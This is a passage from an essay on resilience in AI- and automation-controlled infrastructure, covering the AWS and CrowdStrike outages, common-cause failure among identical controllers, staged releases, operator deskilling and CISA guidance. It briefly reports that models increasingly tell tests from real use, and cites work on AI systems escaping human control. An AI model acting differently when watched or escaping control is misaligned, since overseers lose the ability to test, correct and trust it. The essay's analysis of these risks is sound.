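The database's address was now blank, and none of the copies could install another plan, so staff had to repair it by hand. Running a single copy would have prevented the clash, but if that copy had failed, all updates would have stopped.

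Staff restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. During the outage, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them. It tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added work to the queue. In ecological terms, the software had entered a second regime, which sustained itself after the original fault was fixed. Engineers ended this regime by restricting incoming work and restarting machines.

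AWS describes conventional automation, with no learned model involved. An AI controller with several live copies could run into the same kind of clash.

### Diversity, and three controllers that share a fault

Redundancy protects best against unfamiliar shocks when the spare parts differ from one another. Biggs and colleagues note that a system with many similar elements can cope with its usual disturbances and still be vulnerable to a new kind. Traditional farmers who mix trees and crops with different needs reduce this risk, because one disease or drought is unlikely to destroy every harvest.

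Suppose three neighbouring grid operators each use an AI controller that fails in 1% of storms. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one storm in a million. If the operators use identical models that always fail together, all three fail in one storm in a hundred.

Real controllers are likely to fall between these extremes. Let $p$ be each controller's chance of failing and $\beta$ the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting all three. Then

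$$P(\text{all three fail}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^3$$

| Share of failures with a common cause ($\beta$) | Chance that all three fail in a storm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even if only 1% of failures have a common cause, a joint failure is about 100 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. Buying from three vendors may therefore achieve little if all three train their controllers in the same simulator. If the simulator leaves out line failures, all three controllers may learn to run their lines at 98% of capacity. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) note in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that a few frontier models and datasets dominate AI, which makes common causes more likely wherever operators build on them.

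Diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely, but it does not reduce the average number of failures. At least one of three independent controllers fails in about 3% of storms, compared with 1% for three identical ones, which all fail together. Diversity is therefore worth paying for when simultaneous failures do disproportionate harm. Suppose losing one controller costs £1 million, losing two costs £10 million and losing all three costs £100 million. The expected loss per storm is then £1 million with identical controllers and about £32,000 with independent ones. If each failure costs £1 million regardless of the others, the expected loss is £30,000 either way.

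An operator may even do better with a slightly worse model that its neighbours do not use. If two of the three controllers fail in 2% of storms instead of 1%, but all three fail independently, they fail together in one storm in 250,000. However, there are two-thirds more controller failures overall, and each model needs separate contracts, training and security updates.

### The CrowdStrike outage

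On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time more than eight million devices had crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of threat detection that developers had defined with 21 input fields, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. In tests, they had set the 21st field to accept any value, so the software never tried to read it. The 19 July update made the software look for a 21st value, which caused it to read past the end of the list and crash the machine.

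More diversity could have helped in the outage, both in customers' backup systems and in CrowdStrike's own checks. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, so an organisation that ran its backup systems on either would have kept those backups. The company's checks were too alike, because several rounds of testing all used the permissive setting in the last field. The program that validated updates was built on the false assumption that the machine would supply 21 inputs, so more checks of the same kind would not have found the error.

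The CrowdStrike outage shows what happens when one supplier can change millions of machines at once, as the supplier of a widely used AI controller might be able to do. It is not evidence that AI is unreliable, because CrowdStrike distinguishes the type of update that caused it from its AI models.

### Modularity and mutual aid

A modular system has groups of closely linked parts, with few links between the groups. In a set of separate lakes, for example, a disturbance in one may never reach the next. But links also help systems recover. Damaged coral reefs regrow faster when they are connected to surviving ones. Biggs and colleagues conclude that resilience seems highest at moderate levels of connection, though few field studies have tested this directly. An engineer cannot use this conclusion to calculate how many links a grid should have.

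AWS divides its cloud into regions, and this division partly contained an outage in one region in October 2025. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates lagged. But some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in the region that had failed.

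InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage prompted debate about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. Leaving would remove one shared cause of failure, but each company would have to prevent and repair its own outages, probably with fewer specialists.

Modularity also makes reserves more expensive, because separate regions need more reserve in total than regions that share it. Suppose four regions each hold 100 MW of reserve against random fluctuations in demand. If the fluctuations are independent, equally large and normally distributed, a shared reserve of 200 MW, half the separate total, gives the pool the same chance of running short as each region had alone.

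In the Iberian blackout, the link to Spain brought down Portugal's grid, but several attempts to restart regions without outside help failed. A link that operators can disconnect in an emergency and reconnect afterwards may therefore be better than a permanent connection or none, if it disconnects quickly enough.

### Slow changes and staged releases

Slow changes can determine how large a shock a system survives. On coral reefs, parrotfish eat the seaweed that would otherwise take over after heat kills coral, so a reef that has lost its parrotfish can look healthy until the next heatwave. Slow changes can also be harder to reverse later. Trees spread into grassland when people suppress fires, and once the trees are large enough, fire no longer kills them and people have to cut them down.

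In infrastructure, the slow changes include growing demand, postponed maintenance and changes in the AI itself. An AI model can lose accuracy as the process it controls drifts away from its training data. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's update may also change how an AI tool behaves without changing the baseline that utilities keep under CIP-010, a North American grid security standard. The utility's change review might then miss the update. A utility could guard against this by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every update, which would take a modest amount of staff time. Someone also has to act on the results in time, which did not happen with Spain's voltage rules.

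Managers who smooth out variation lose chances to learn, but they can regain some through deliberate experiments. Ecologists recommend trying different policies in different places and comparing the results. Software companies can do something similar with a staged release, in which an update goes to a few machines first and reaches more only if those keep working. CrowdStrike did not stage its faulty July 2024 update, but it has since introduced staged releases and now lets customers choose when and where to install such updates. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the machines it crashed, and the company had stopped there, about 80,000 would have failed instead of eight million.

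The drawback is that machines updated last stay exposed for longer to the new attacks that CrowdStrike's updates are meant to detect. Biggs and colleagues also caution that experiments can mislead when they are too short or cover too small an area. A day-long trial would catch a crash but not the slow harm in the OPA blackout model, where skilled operators made the grid more fragile as demand grew.

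Staged releases have a further advantage for general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A small live trial may therefore reveal behaviour that a laboratory test would miss, though on a power grid it also carries real risk.

### Operators who rarely operate

Holling and Meffe described how successful control of nature leads people to depend on that control, and the same could happen in a control room. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. The document does not estimate how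 quickly staff lose these skills.

An AI controller that clears most faults could leave human operators with very little practice. Suppose ten operators share 50 line overloads a year, or five each. If the AI clears 98% of them, only one a year is left, so each operator handles one every ten years on average. The remaining overloads will also tend to be hard, because the AI could not clear them. Regular simulator drills could replace much of the lost practice, but the staff time they take reduces the saving from automation.

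The AWS outage offers some evidence about experts who have to take over from automation. Engineers traced the original fault in 50 minutes, but they had no established procedure for when the server-management software became stuck. They tried several remedies over nearly two hours before they began the restarts that worked. They had never needed to recover the software from this state, and nothing suggests that they had lost an old skill. AWS is now building tests of the recovery process. Operators who supervise an AI controller will likewise need to know how it behaves after a long interruption, as well as how people ran the system before it was installed.

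Schön and colleagues argue more broadly that the spread of AI erodes local and Indigenous knowledge and weakens the resilience of communities and the ecosystems they depend on. They draw on a literature review and six interviews, which they present as illustrations. This evidence makes the risk worth studying but does not establish how common it is.

The way operators use AI should also affect how well they keep their skills. CISA argues that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training. The Dutch grid operators who choose among an AI tool's suggested plans still practise judging the state of the grid. The Swiss balancing staff, who no longer approve each activation, get less of that practice.

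### Whether a service can run with the AI switched off

AWS switched off some of its automation during and after the outage, which gives a limited answer for conventional software. Automatic health checks had been failing on new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived, so the system withdrew working capacity. Engineers disabled the automatic withdrawal for about four and a half hours, and the connection errors stopped. In every region, AWS also disabled the software that had blanked the database's address until it could fix the fault. The company calls such automation crucial for keeping hundreds of thousands of address records up to date, so running without it was presumably temporary.

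A physical system also needs enough margin for its backup controls to take over safely. The data-centre cooling agent described earlier responds in under ten seconds, while conventional controls take three to five minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that after a surge in computing, equipment warms by 1°C a minute until the cooling responds. It would warm by less than 0.2°C under the agent and by 3 to 5°C under conventional controls. An operator who relies on the agent's speed to run equipment only 2°C below its temperature limit could not safely switch to conventional controls during a surge. The operator could keep a 5°C margin, which gives up some of the saving, or reduce the computing load before switching.

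This affects whether anyone would use an off switch. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. He is writing about catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control, and he counts long overdependence on AI as one possible cause. The same reasoning applies to a single control room, where staff will hesitate to switch off a misbehaving controller if they expect a blackout to follow.

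### What official guidance asks for

CISA's guidance puts several of these rules into practical form. It advises owners and operators of infrastructure to:

- consider whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI;
- make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the system falls back;
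- include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency procedures;
- negotiate control over when AI features are on, and ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. The advice is voluntary and addresses organisations one at a time, so an operator could follow all of it and still use the same model as all its neighbours. Only a regulator or an industry body is well placed to see how many operators depend on one supplier.

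The US standards institute NIST is preparing more detailed guidance. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose a risk-management profile for AI in critical infrastructure that would cover fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually under stress instead of collapsing. NIST was still inviting contributions in April 2026, and operators would not be required to follow the profile.

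Rules on how AI's electricity use affects the grid are closer to becoming binding. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that the North American reliability organisation NERC and the US grid operator PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November. The proposals concern data centres and other large computing loads, not AI that controls a grid.

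### When more automation is the safer choice

Keeping people in charge can reduce resilience. CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. But the Iberian cascade began too fast for people to respond, and switching the idle reactors automatically would have been safer than requiring human approval.

AI can also look for early signs of equipment faults and, like the trained battery controller in the previous section, work out a response to an attack far faster than people can. CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said that AI "holds tremendous promise" for the performance and resilience of operational technology if operators are vigilant (Beard, 2025, *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*).

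Speed does not always require AI, however. A fixed rule that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set level is fast, cheap and easy to test. The case for a learned controller is stronger when the right response depends on many conditions, and its operator can still limit how much it may change in one step. AWS is adding a similar limit on how much capacity its health checks can withdraw when they fail. But such a limit also slows the controller when a large change is needed.
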